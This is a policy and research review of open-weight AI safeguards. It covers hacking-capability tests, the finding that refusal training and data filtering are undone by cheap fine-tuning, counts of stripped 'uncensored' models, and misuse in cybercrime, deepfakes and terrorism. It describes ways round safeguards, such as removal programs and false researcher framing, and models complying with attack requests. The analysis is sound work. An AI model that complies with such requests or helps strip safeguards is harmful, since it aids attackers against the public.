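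Fasano and colleagues' claim about safeguards deserves the most caution. They report that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the methods and knows its own defences well, so an outsider's comparison might favour Claude less. The finding about GLM-5.3 is easier to believe, because Irregular reports that the model refused none of the 13 attack tasks it was given. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn notes that Anthropic has a financial motive to discourage the use of open models, but concludes that the company is right this time.

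### From a test score to an attack

The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. "The Last Ones" has no defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Its builders also made sure that it could be completed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one complete success only that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and has already given it access. Many real organisations, though not large banks, have systems like this.

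Memory can inflate scores as well. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source programs and asking the model to find them. Pogorelec reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted change by comparison, but that wouldn't help it find a flaw that was there all along, which is what a real attacker usually wants. Cutting off the model's internet access doesn't solve the problem, since the model learned the code during training.

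Other features of the tests lower the scores. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. A determined attacker would make that effort. An attacker may also need only one success, and can keep trying with a model such as GLM-5.3, which failed in 88% of Anthropic's attempts.

Capability tests don't measure how many people want to use a model's capabilities or what they would achieve. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and victims often don't know what tools an attacker used.

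The same skills are useful for defence. Organisations that Anthropic trusted with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. A model gets the same score on an exploit test whether attackers or defenders will use it, so the score can't show which group gains more. This limits the tests' use in estimating marginal risk, because they show fairly well what a new open-weight model can do that older ones could not, but not how much of the extra ability would go into attacks.

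### What the safeguards were holding back

In its 2026 capability tests, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals in place, even though the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models in the study by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI failed under modification. For the American models, CAISI switched off the external filters so that it could compare what the models could do rather than what their providers allow.

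Refusals hardly affected the hacking results because the models rarely refused during the tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 questions that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten long exploit-writing tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks that the British and American testers set, and the UK institute reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The scores are therefore close to what each model could achieve with its safeguards removed and no further training. A copy also trained to attack, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, might do better.

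Refusals matter more in biology, but there is less evidence about them. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than American ones. CAISI recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is still more informative about what an open-weight model could contribute to a biological weapon once its refusals are removed, even though gpt-oss is more than a year old.

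Researchers use "safety gap" to mean the difference between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them. This gap will probably widen as models improve. A model too weak to write a working exploit has a gap of zero on that task, whether or not it refuses. If a stronger model could succeed in 12% of attempts but refuses them all, its gap is 12 percentage points, and a still more capable model that also refuses would have a larger one. Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the Waterloo lab behind the study of 21 models, likewise says in the University of Waterloo's account that the potential consequences of removing safety features grow as open-weight models become more powerful. The 2026 capability tests can't confirm this prediction, because the testers did not compare copies of the same model with and without safeguards.

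The prediction also assumes that a model with its safeguards in place refuses harmful requests. The unmodified GLM-5.3 carried out Irregular's attacks, so its safety gap on those tasks was about zero, and removing its safeguards would have given an attacker almost nothing. A small gap can mean either that a model is too weak to be dangerous or that its safeguards prevented little in the first place.

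## Tests of safeguards built to survive modification, and their cost to ordinary users

A developer could also close the safety gap with a durable safeguard, one designed to survive changes to the weights. Researchers have tried to build one by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, removing knowledge from a finished model, and training a model so that harmful fine-tuning fails or ruins the model. Filtering the data has lasted longest in tests, but in the two cases researchers have priced, they now estimate that undoing it takes less than $100 of computing.

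A safeguard that really lasted would stop determined misusers too, but good-faith users could no longer switch it off.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals can't expose knowledge the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test of this idea. The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). One model was trained on the unfiltered text, and for the others the team first removed documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon.

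The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist that included "pathogen". In the main phase of training, the team dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the total. For the final phase, which uses more specialised text, they tried two versions. One dropped every flagged document, and the other used a small language model to select which flagged documents to drop. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

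To avoid testing the models on real weapons work, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public quiz on related but fairly harmless knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this quiz, so the team removed the questions that a model could guess and added a harder format that never shows the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

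The team then trained the models further on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run more for little money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain, since the makers of the WMDP quizzes and document collections spent more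 than $200,000 on them, and real weapons material would presumably be harder to assemble.

A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a passage could also read it without a model's help. But a novice may need a model to explain what the passage means. The test can't settle this, because the team deliberately wrote questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the summary.

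The initial effect of filtering seems to grow with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. But the models in all these studies are small. The largest, in *Deep Ignorance*, had 6.9 billion weights, while gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion.

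There is less evidence from commercial practice, and it is less encouraging. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at data filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. They can't compare developers precisely because the documents published with models often omit how much data the developer filtered. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still rates data filtering as the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release.

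In the October 2026 follow-up, Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models. These learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as ordinary language models learn from sentences, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. They could also help someone design a dangerous virus, so the developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left viral data out of the training set. Maiwald and colleagues did the same with models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on the viral proteins they had withheld. With less than $80 of computing, even the largest model regained its lost performance on the two abilities they tracked. The cost rose with model size, from roughly $15 for a model with 650 million weights, and they think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

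The sequences in this experiment were public, so the attacker could get them almost for free. Filtering therefore seems to delay attackers mostly where the missing material is hard to get. Maiwald and colleagues similarly suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as to the models. One of their results supports this. When they withheld only some virus families, the model did worse mainly on those, so it couldn't easily make up for the missing data by learning from related viruses.

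### Removing knowledge after training

Developers have to decide whether to filter training data before an expensive training run begins. "Unlearning" methods are much cheaper to try because they work on a finished model. One of the best known, RMU, trains the model a little further so that its internal calculations become close to random noise when it processes text on the unwanted subject, but stay the same for other text. Circuit breaking, a related method, redirects the calculations for unwanted text away from their usual course.

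A model treated this way can fail a test of the targeted knowledge, but that knowledge often comes back quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. The usual explanation is that these methods block access to the knowledge but leave most of it in the weights. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, circuit breaking wore off quickly even with fine-tuning on Wikipedia, so honest users could lose this safeguard by accident, just as they can lose refusals.

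Rathi and Radford found that their largest model needed 13 times as much medical text to recover from word-by-word filtering as from RMU.

Unlearning may still be worth adding to a model trained on filtered data. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method, stopped models from using biological information supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But the combination failed when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

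### Training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning

In the most direct approach, the developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes less progress. Some versions aim to make the model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm.

Inventors of these methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. According to Casper and colleagues, the best result in tests by other researchers is several hundred. The University of Waterloo's test of 21 models, reported in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), included five versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened in various ways. The Waterloo team scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and counted an attack only if the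 model kept at least 90% of its general ability. The table shows two of the hardened versions: TAR, which uses simulated attacks, and CRL, which builds on circuit breaking.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Score on a general test (MMLU-Pro) | Worst harmfulness score after tampering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not hardened | about 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL | about 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 18% | 0.76 |

CRL did not reduce the model's general ability, but it gave almost no protection. TAR gave a little protection but made the model unusable for most purposes. About 8 points of TAR's 27-point drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

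When Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves, none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut Llama models' scores on the general test from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing on a test with ten options per question. The models still complied with most harmful requests after tampering. SDD, designed to make a model degrade under malicious fine-tuning, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of an unprotected model's on two of the three models tested.

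The defences did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with only 2% harmful examples. A carefully tuned version of one method, Booster, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Such weak tampering looks more like a company fine-tuning on carelessly chosen data than a determined attack. Methods that can't stop deliberate misuse might therefore still help honest developers avoid accidentally removing a model's refusals.

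### What good-faith users lose

Hardening a model with TAR makes it worse for everyone who uses it, whatever they use it for. Data filtering mainly hurts people who work in or near the removed subject, and how much it hurts them depends on what the developer chooses to remove.

*Deep Ignorance* gives a rough idea of how much harmless material a blunt filter removes. In the final phase of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding the second check lowered that to 4.96%, clearing nearly half of what the blocklist had flagged. The team chose to err toward filtering too much, and expects better classifiers to reduce the loss of harmless material.

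Filtering can remove almost all of a model's ability in the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford's models, filtered to remove medical knowledge, scored close to chance on questions from American and Indian medical exams. They answered ordinary health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one answered that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The models did slightly worse in biology, a closely related subject, and the researchers saw no noticeable change in other sciences or the humanities. Nobody proposes to publish a model without medical knowledge, but a developer who filtered out virology could leave a vaccine researcher about as badly served as these models would leave a doctor.

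In the protein models, filtering can also weaken the wrong predictions. Filtering out all viruses did the most damage to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.34 for retroviruses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. Maiwald and colleagues found that predictions tended to worsen most for the viruses the models had originally handled best. These figures are rough because they come from six sets of laboratory measurements for retroviruses and nine for the influenza family. Still, this filter would have made the models much less useful to HIV researchers while barely affecting predictions about flu viruses, which are among those that worry biosecurity experts. Researchers who work on non-viral proteins would have lost almost nothing.

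Filtered models are also harder to adapt. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered protein models on the same laboratory results, some of them from viruses. The filtered model improved a lot but still finished 0.06 behind the unfiltered one on viral tests. Models trained to resist fine-tuning might also be harder for a hospital to adapt to its style of notes. Hossain and colleagues measured general ability and harmfulness, but those measurements don't show how well a hardened model learns a new legitimate task.

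None of these experiments had practising doctors or biologists use a filtered model in their work. Quiz scores may overstate what these users would lose, since the model can use a paper they put into the prompt. The scores may also understate the loss, because specialists often want a model to suggest something that isn't in the paper.

### Specialists who need the missing knowledge

A virologist who wants fewer refusals can switch to a copy of an open-weight model that has had its refusals removed. If virology was filtered out of the training data, the virologist has to train the model on it. This is quite feasible for protein models, given public data and $80, but it is equally feasible for a misuser with the same skills. Filtering therefore separates people by their data and expertise, which are a poor guide to their intentions. It probably stops most casual misusers, at least until someone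 publishes a copy with the knowledge restored. A filter that nobody could reverse would avoid that problem, but it would also leave the virologist with no way to opt out.

The usual answer is to offer more than one version. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle biological tasks, proposes that developers restrict everyone's access to help with evading the checks on DNA orders, but suggests they could offer help with laboratory robots in tiers. However, training a separate filtered model for each group of users would be extremely expensive.

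In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to produce several versions of a language model from one training run. They added small modules to the model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text on virology always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the shared part of the model, so most of the specialist knowledge collected in the module. Deleting the module removed most of that knowledge. The result was close to that of training five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the computing.

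Their method also worked better with incomplete labels, which matters because no developer can label a huge training set perfectly. When only half the text had labels, models trained with ordinary filtering performed about as well on the subjects it was meant to remove as a normal model that had completed 85% of its training. With modules, the figure was 60%.

A developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing the weights and keep the full model for vetted specialists. The durability of this method has been tested only lightly. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Vetted access also works better for a hosted model than for a download, because a specialist who receives the full weights can pass them on. A simpler option for hosted models, which O'Brien and colleagues mention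 in a footnote, is to leave the knowledge out of the model and let it consult a restricted database when it is working for a trusted user.

### Knowledge that cannot be cleanly separated

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents and that most users never need. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can remove knowledge of whole fields of science or engineering fairly durably, but that it has failed on some narrower scientific topics and on general tendencies such as producing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up such tendencies from almost anywhere, but can learn the details of a laboratory method only from the few texts that describe them.

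Harmless and hazardous knowledge are harder to separate in much of cybersecurity, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers and may have to write an exploit to show that a flaw is serious. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) studied another way to restrict dual-use knowledge. For biology, general text from Wikipedia was enough to preserve the model's harmless knowledge. For cybersecurity, the researchers had to add nearly 3,000 questions on harmless security topics, because this knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind that the model otherwise tended to refuse too much.

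Roland and colleagues separated a cybersecurity module from the rest of their model, but they measured success by how well the model predicted the text of security papers. A model could predict that text poorly and still find flaws in software, because its shared part had learned from a lot of ordinary code. The researchers acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

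Some researchers think that developers shouldn't try to remove these skills. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need AI with offensive abilities. It also notes that data on complex real attacks is hard to obtain. If so, models would have to get much of their hacking skill from general programming and from practice, and filtering documents may do little to remove it. For instance, no document filter would have removed the skill that GLM-5.3 gained through practice.

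Developers also have a commercial reason to keep some abilities that attackers could use. Bengio and colleagues' example is coding, which is very valuable to honest customers. A company can leave weapons-related biology out of a model and lose few customers, but a model that can't reason about insecure code would be a worse programmer.

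## Stripped models in circulation and the record of misuse

Many people have published copies of open-weight models with the refusals removed. These stripped models are fairly easy to count because most are on public websites, but it is much harder to find out who uses them and for what.

### The most detailed count

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained any of 18 terms, such as "uncensored", "unrestricted" and "jailbreak". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding the files of one model, from 1,303 accounts. These made up less than 0.5 per cent of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time.

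The site had recorded 43.1 million downloads of the models in the sample combined, with no figure for about one repository in ten. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary small model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million by itself.

The top five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the 60% figure for the top 5% of accounts, or about 65 accounts, but that can't be right if 20 accounts supplied nearly 86%.) The busiest account hosted 1,593 repositories. Its owner, like most of the others near the top, seems to be an individual or a small team with an efficient system for converting and uploading models.

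Much of this work is repackaging. More than half of the repositories contain files in a format meant for home computers, and uploaders often publish the same model at several levels of compression, so the figure of 8,608 is closer to a count of packages than of distinct models. The most common size was about 8 billion weights, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The typical stripped model in 2025 was far smaller than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had to run on data-centre chips.

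Sokhansanj also tested whether such models refuse less, by giving 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The prompts were requests for things like election disinformation, instructions for crimes and ways around regulations, nearly all worded plainly with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its judgments of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of cases.

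The modified models complied, at least in part, with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. One unmodified model raised its group's average by complying with 39%, while the other four complied with 18% or less. Compliance rose most for harmful instructions, such as scripts for fraudulent messages, from almost nothing to more than 75%. Size made no consistent difference. A model with 14 billion weights came sixth, ahead of several much bigger ones.

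These percentages measure how often models comply with requests, so a confident but useless answer to a criminal counts as compliance. Some of the prompts also tested Chinese rules on matters such as social stability, and many people outside China wouldn't consider breaking those rules misuse.

More importantly, Sokhansanj chose the 20 models partly because they looked modified. The result shows that people can easily find models on Hugging Face that answer most harmful requests, but not how many of the 8,608 would.

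### Why the totals differ

Other counts range from about 6,000 to nearly 12,000, mainly because the people doing the counting were looking for different things.

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counts only models altered by one popular method of removing safeguards. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of these in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July, based on three labels that uploaders use to advertise missing safeguards.

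*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies uncensored models by tracing what they were built from rather than relying on labels. Many uploaders never mention that a model lacks safeguards, but they often list the model they started from and the data they trained it on. The team used these links to map how 17,104 language models were related. They marked 1,218 models they already knew to be uncensored, along with some data sets, and trained a program to infer the status of the rest from the models and data sets they were linked to. It labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers checked 84 of these at random and found that all were uncensored.

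| Count | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| Lin and colleagues, published 2025 | Models linked to known uncensored models or data | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj, September 2025 | Models matching any of 18 search terms | 8,608 |
| NPR, May 2026 | Models altered by one removal method | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker, July 2026 | Models carrying any of three labels | over 6,500 |

The totals in the table can't be compared over time, even though they seem to decline from top to bottom. NPR's tenfold rise is the only growth figure based on the same measure at two different times, and part of that rise may come from people switching from older methods.

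Lin and colleagues also use the broadest definition, counting any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, even if it never had any. Their most popular example, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had safeguards to strip. Its French developer published it without refusal training so that others could build on it. Its downloads alone equal more than 40% of Sokhansanj's total for 8,608 repositories, so a single decision about what to include can greatly change the apparent scale of the problem.

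Sokhansanj's search terms miss any stripped model whose uploader doesn't advertise the fact. They can also match models that haven't been stripped. "Roleplay" picks up models made for interactive fiction, and "unsafe" could presumably match a description that merely warns about unsafe output.

### From downloads to users

A download count is a poor guide to the number of users, because one person may download a model many times and Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person. Someone who runs a model on a new rented server each working day could add about 250 downloads a year, and automated software can do the same without anyone noticing.

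Download counts can also understate use, because a website needs to download a model only once to offer it to thousands of visitors. Users can also pass copies to one another, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other hosting platforms. Few of the big commercial services seem to offer stripped models, though. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models.

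Even an exact number of users wouldn't show how many of them meant harm. The people who download stripped models include novelists, security testers, curious hobbyists and researchers like Sokhansanj, who downloaded 20 of them for the test. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular program for removing refusals, claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). He has an obvious interest in believing this, and it is hard to see how he could know, because his users run the models on their own computers too. His critics have the same difficulty. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, calls the models "a natural magnet for the bad guys" in Stokel-Walker's article, which is plausible but also unmeasured.

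The counts confirm that stripped copies of popular language models are easy to find, as the last row of the worked example assumed. They don't measure what share of casual misusers look for one.

### Criminal and commercial services

Lin and colleagues then looked for uncensored models inside working products. They searched seven public directories of AI tools and identified 188 web applications whose underlying models they could trace. Of these, 52 ran on uncensored models. They found another 229 such applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and most of those offered unrestricted chat. On three underground forums they found 32 listings involving uncensored models, mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking.

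One of these services reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. If all of them paid, that would come to about $280,000 a month.

The study's title refers to cybercrime, but much of what it covers is sexual content. The researchers count four activities as malicious: sexual or otherwise explicit role-play, explicit storytelling, hacking and writing malicious code. Explicit fiction about adults is legal in many countries, but some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children, so the first two categories mix lawful entertainment with serious abuse. The total of 52 applications doesn't separate the two, so it can't be read as a count of criminal enterprises.

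The lack of refusals probably did matter for the explicit services. A company can't easily sell erotic chat with a model that keeps refusing, and it would risk losing its account by using a hosted model against the provider's rules. This is an inference from how the products work, because Lin and colleagues didn't test whether the same services could have run on an ordinary open-weight model with clever instructions.

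The case is weaker for hacking and malicious code. The forum listings show that criminals trade and recommend uncensored models, but the study doesn't trace any listing to a victim. Experienced users explain to newcomers how to build a free substitute for WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots that criminals sell to each other. Someone who builds one might otherwise have paid for the commercial version, in which case the uncensored model saved them money and added little harm.

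NPR describes an exchange that comes closer to showing a safeguard hindering misuse. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get around a model's refusals, and another user recommended a program for removing them. The refusals had evidently been a nuisance to the would-be fraudster. Alice, an AI security company that sells safety testing to model developers, found the exchange. NPR doesn't report whether the calls were ever made.

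By late 2026 some uploaders were advertising stripped models specifically for attacks. Stokel-Walker found several on Hugging Face, including a version of GLM-5.3 whose creators claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face had removed one such model in October but left others up. These advertisements are decent evidence of what the uploaders intend, but they don't show that buyers or downloaders have attacked anyone, and uploaders have reason to exaggerate.

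A weak stripped model may also be more useful in combination with a better one. Sokhansanj cites a laboratory demonstration in which researchers got basic malicious software from an uncensored model and then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. The demonstration doesn't show that criminals have done this, but if they do, investigators could find only the second step in a hosted provider's records. The demonstration also supports Williams and colleagues' doubt about comparing models one at a time, since each may add something to the other.

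### Sexual images of real people

The large counts of stripped models, including the best-documented one, leave out image generators. Sokhansanj excluded them because they tend to be much smaller than language models. People routinely alter image generators and run them at home, which makes them even harder to track. People also use them to make fraudulent deepfakes and pornography, the best-documented kind of misuse.

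In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from such models to be considerable. In June 2026, Transformer, which published Stokel-Walker's article, reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of senior American political figures, including a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet.

The modification matters here because fine-tuning an image model to depict a particular person gives it a new ability, whereas stripping the refusals from a language model mostly exposes what it could already do. Good refusal training would not have prevented the fine-tuning.

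NPR notes that people have generated deepfake images of child sexual abuse with popular chatbots whose safeguards were in place, as well as with altered open-weight models. Several X users told their followers that they had used stripped models to make pornography, but NPR doesn't report that these images depicted real people, and pornography that depicts no real person is often legal. A finished picture usually doesn't show which model made it. There is strong evidence that altered image models have harmed real people, but much weaker evidence about their share of the total harm.

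### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, keeps a list of cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack. By July 2026, the list included more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths.

The total counts all deaths in the attacks, including any that would have happened without AI. An attacker may have asked a chatbot something that a search engine would have answered just as well. The total also doesn't separate stripped models from ordinary ones. It is good evidence that violent people use AI, but it provides almost no evidence about removable safeguards.

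The organisation has also tested how models respond to terrorists' questions. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on subjects ranging from explosives to avoiding surveillance. It took one answer per question, without following up or using tricks to get around refusals. Two of the models were stripped copies that anyone could download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

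The unmodified models were less of an obstacle than that contrast implies. Across the test, models complied with 17% of requests when the user openly stated a harmful purpose and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. Someone planning an attack can lie about their purpose, so a stripped model still removes many refusals for them, but fewer than a comparison based on users who admit harmful intent would suggest. Protection also varied by subject, with the models refusing about 80% of requests about explosives but complying with roughly two-thirds of those about staying undetected and planning operations with AI agents.

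Only one case in NPR's account links a would-be terrorist to a model without safeguards, and it shows at most that the person used one. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group, someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how to blow up a building in the United States. The person may have been boasting. NPR does not confirm which model it was, whether its answers were right or whether a normal model would have refused, and reports no attack that followed.

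Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre funded by the US government, worries more about encouragement than about information. He told NPR that some stripped models respond enthusiastically to talk of building a bomb, and that this could push an isolated person further. If he is right, the usual comparison with search engines leaves out part of the harm, because a search engine doesn't encourage the user. But he was describing demonstrations, and people, including parents whose children harmed themselves, have also accused safeguarded chatbots of encouraging vulnerable users.

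In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a future event. The list of 30 cases is compatible with this if those attackers used AI to help with guns, vehicles or simple bombs, as they presumably did. The kind of attack that would most clearly justify blunt restrictions on open-weight models had not yet happened.

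### Nathan Lambert and the missing attacks

Most recorded cases of misuse are small. People who favour open weights have asked why there aren't bigger ones, if stripped models are as dangerous as critics claim. The argument became much more intense in 2026, when open-weight models became good at hacking.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 2026), Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, points out that AI good enough to write convincing scam messages had been widely available for a few years, yet attackers had not completely changed how they work. His explanation is that skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation by traditional means, so they have less to gain from AI than defenders do.

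Saxe argues that attackers can make an open-weight model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its safety training and fine-tuning it for attacks. He also argues that they are unlikely to depend on hosted models whose providers watch for abuse. The second claim fits poorly with Anthropic's reports of criminals who got a good deal of work out of Claude before the company stopped them. But those reports are a biased sample. Nobody has comparable records for stripped models, so hosted models would dominate the public record even if most criminals preferred stripped ones.

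Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued the point most persistently and has been the most open about his doubts. In April, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, he published *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. In it, he admitted that this case was more complicated than earlier scares about open weights, because the fears about GPT-4, especially those about biology, had been fairly hypothetical, while the weaknesses of the world's computer systems were real and present.

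GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do. On 6 October, Lambert pointed to the lack of serious attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected that such a leak would have clearly increased security incidents, but by accelerating an existing trend rather than causing a sudden jump.

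Lambert mainly argued that people who warned about open-weight models had made a testable prediction that the current models would cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm on an unprecedented scale. After years of speculation, he expected some answers, and he thought the critics would probably be proven wrong.

A rush of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software then followed, which some people called "Black October". The affected software included GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage their code. On 25 October, in part of a podcast titled *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong about open weights and security, and what would change their minds.

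Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he "largely" stood by what he had written but was nervous about it, and noted that he is not a security expert. He mostly withdrew the word "fine", and now expected an expensive and difficult period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software. He thought people who already expected trouble from AI could still call that fine, but that the word was too mild for everyone else.

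Lambert also checked whether anyone had predicted disaster, and found that some had come close. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, had said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written, more vaguely, that the consequences of such abilities spreading could be severe. Lambert conceded that he should have given more credit to those in the AI safety community who had described a new era of instability in more measured terms. Stated this way, the two positions are closer than they looked in the October exchange. Both sides expect more attacks, but they disagree about how many there will be and how well defenders will cope.

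The events of October don't settle that. People usually disclose flaws to let the maker fix them, so a surge of disclosures may mean that defenders are making good use of AI. But attackers can also read the disclosures and target anyone who hasn't yet installed the fix. Lambert cites reports that the workload strained security teams, and reads this as a sign that the system was working. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but warns that the industry has such a long history of thefts that one more is weak evidence of a change.

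Lambert's best example is an experiment by Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. This is a serious result from a model that anyone can download. But an attacker would still have to attract victims to the page and find a way to profit from the files. The attack could fail at either step, which helps explain why there can be alarming test results but little publicly recorded misuse.

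There is no evidence that the attackers in any of the October incidents Lambert discusses used an open-weight model, let alone a stripped one. But investigators often can't tell, because malicious code needn't carry any trace of a model used to help write it. The missing evidence would weaken his critics' case more if investigators routinely checked for model use and published what they found. The lack of attributed attacks is still evidence against the most dramatic predictions, because a collapse of infrastructure would be hard to miss whatever its cause. It is much weaker evidence against a steady rise in ordinary crime, which could be under way without appearing in statistics as AI-related.

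The dispute is also mostly about open weights in general. If someone traced a major attack to GLM-5.3, that would be strong evidence that releasing the weights had mattered, but the model refused so little in Irregular's tests that the attacker might not have needed to strip it. To blame the removal of safeguards, investigators would have to show that the original model would have refused and that the attacker had no equally good way around the refusal. None of the language-model cases described here meets that standard, and only the case of the fraudster who asked about scam calls comes close.

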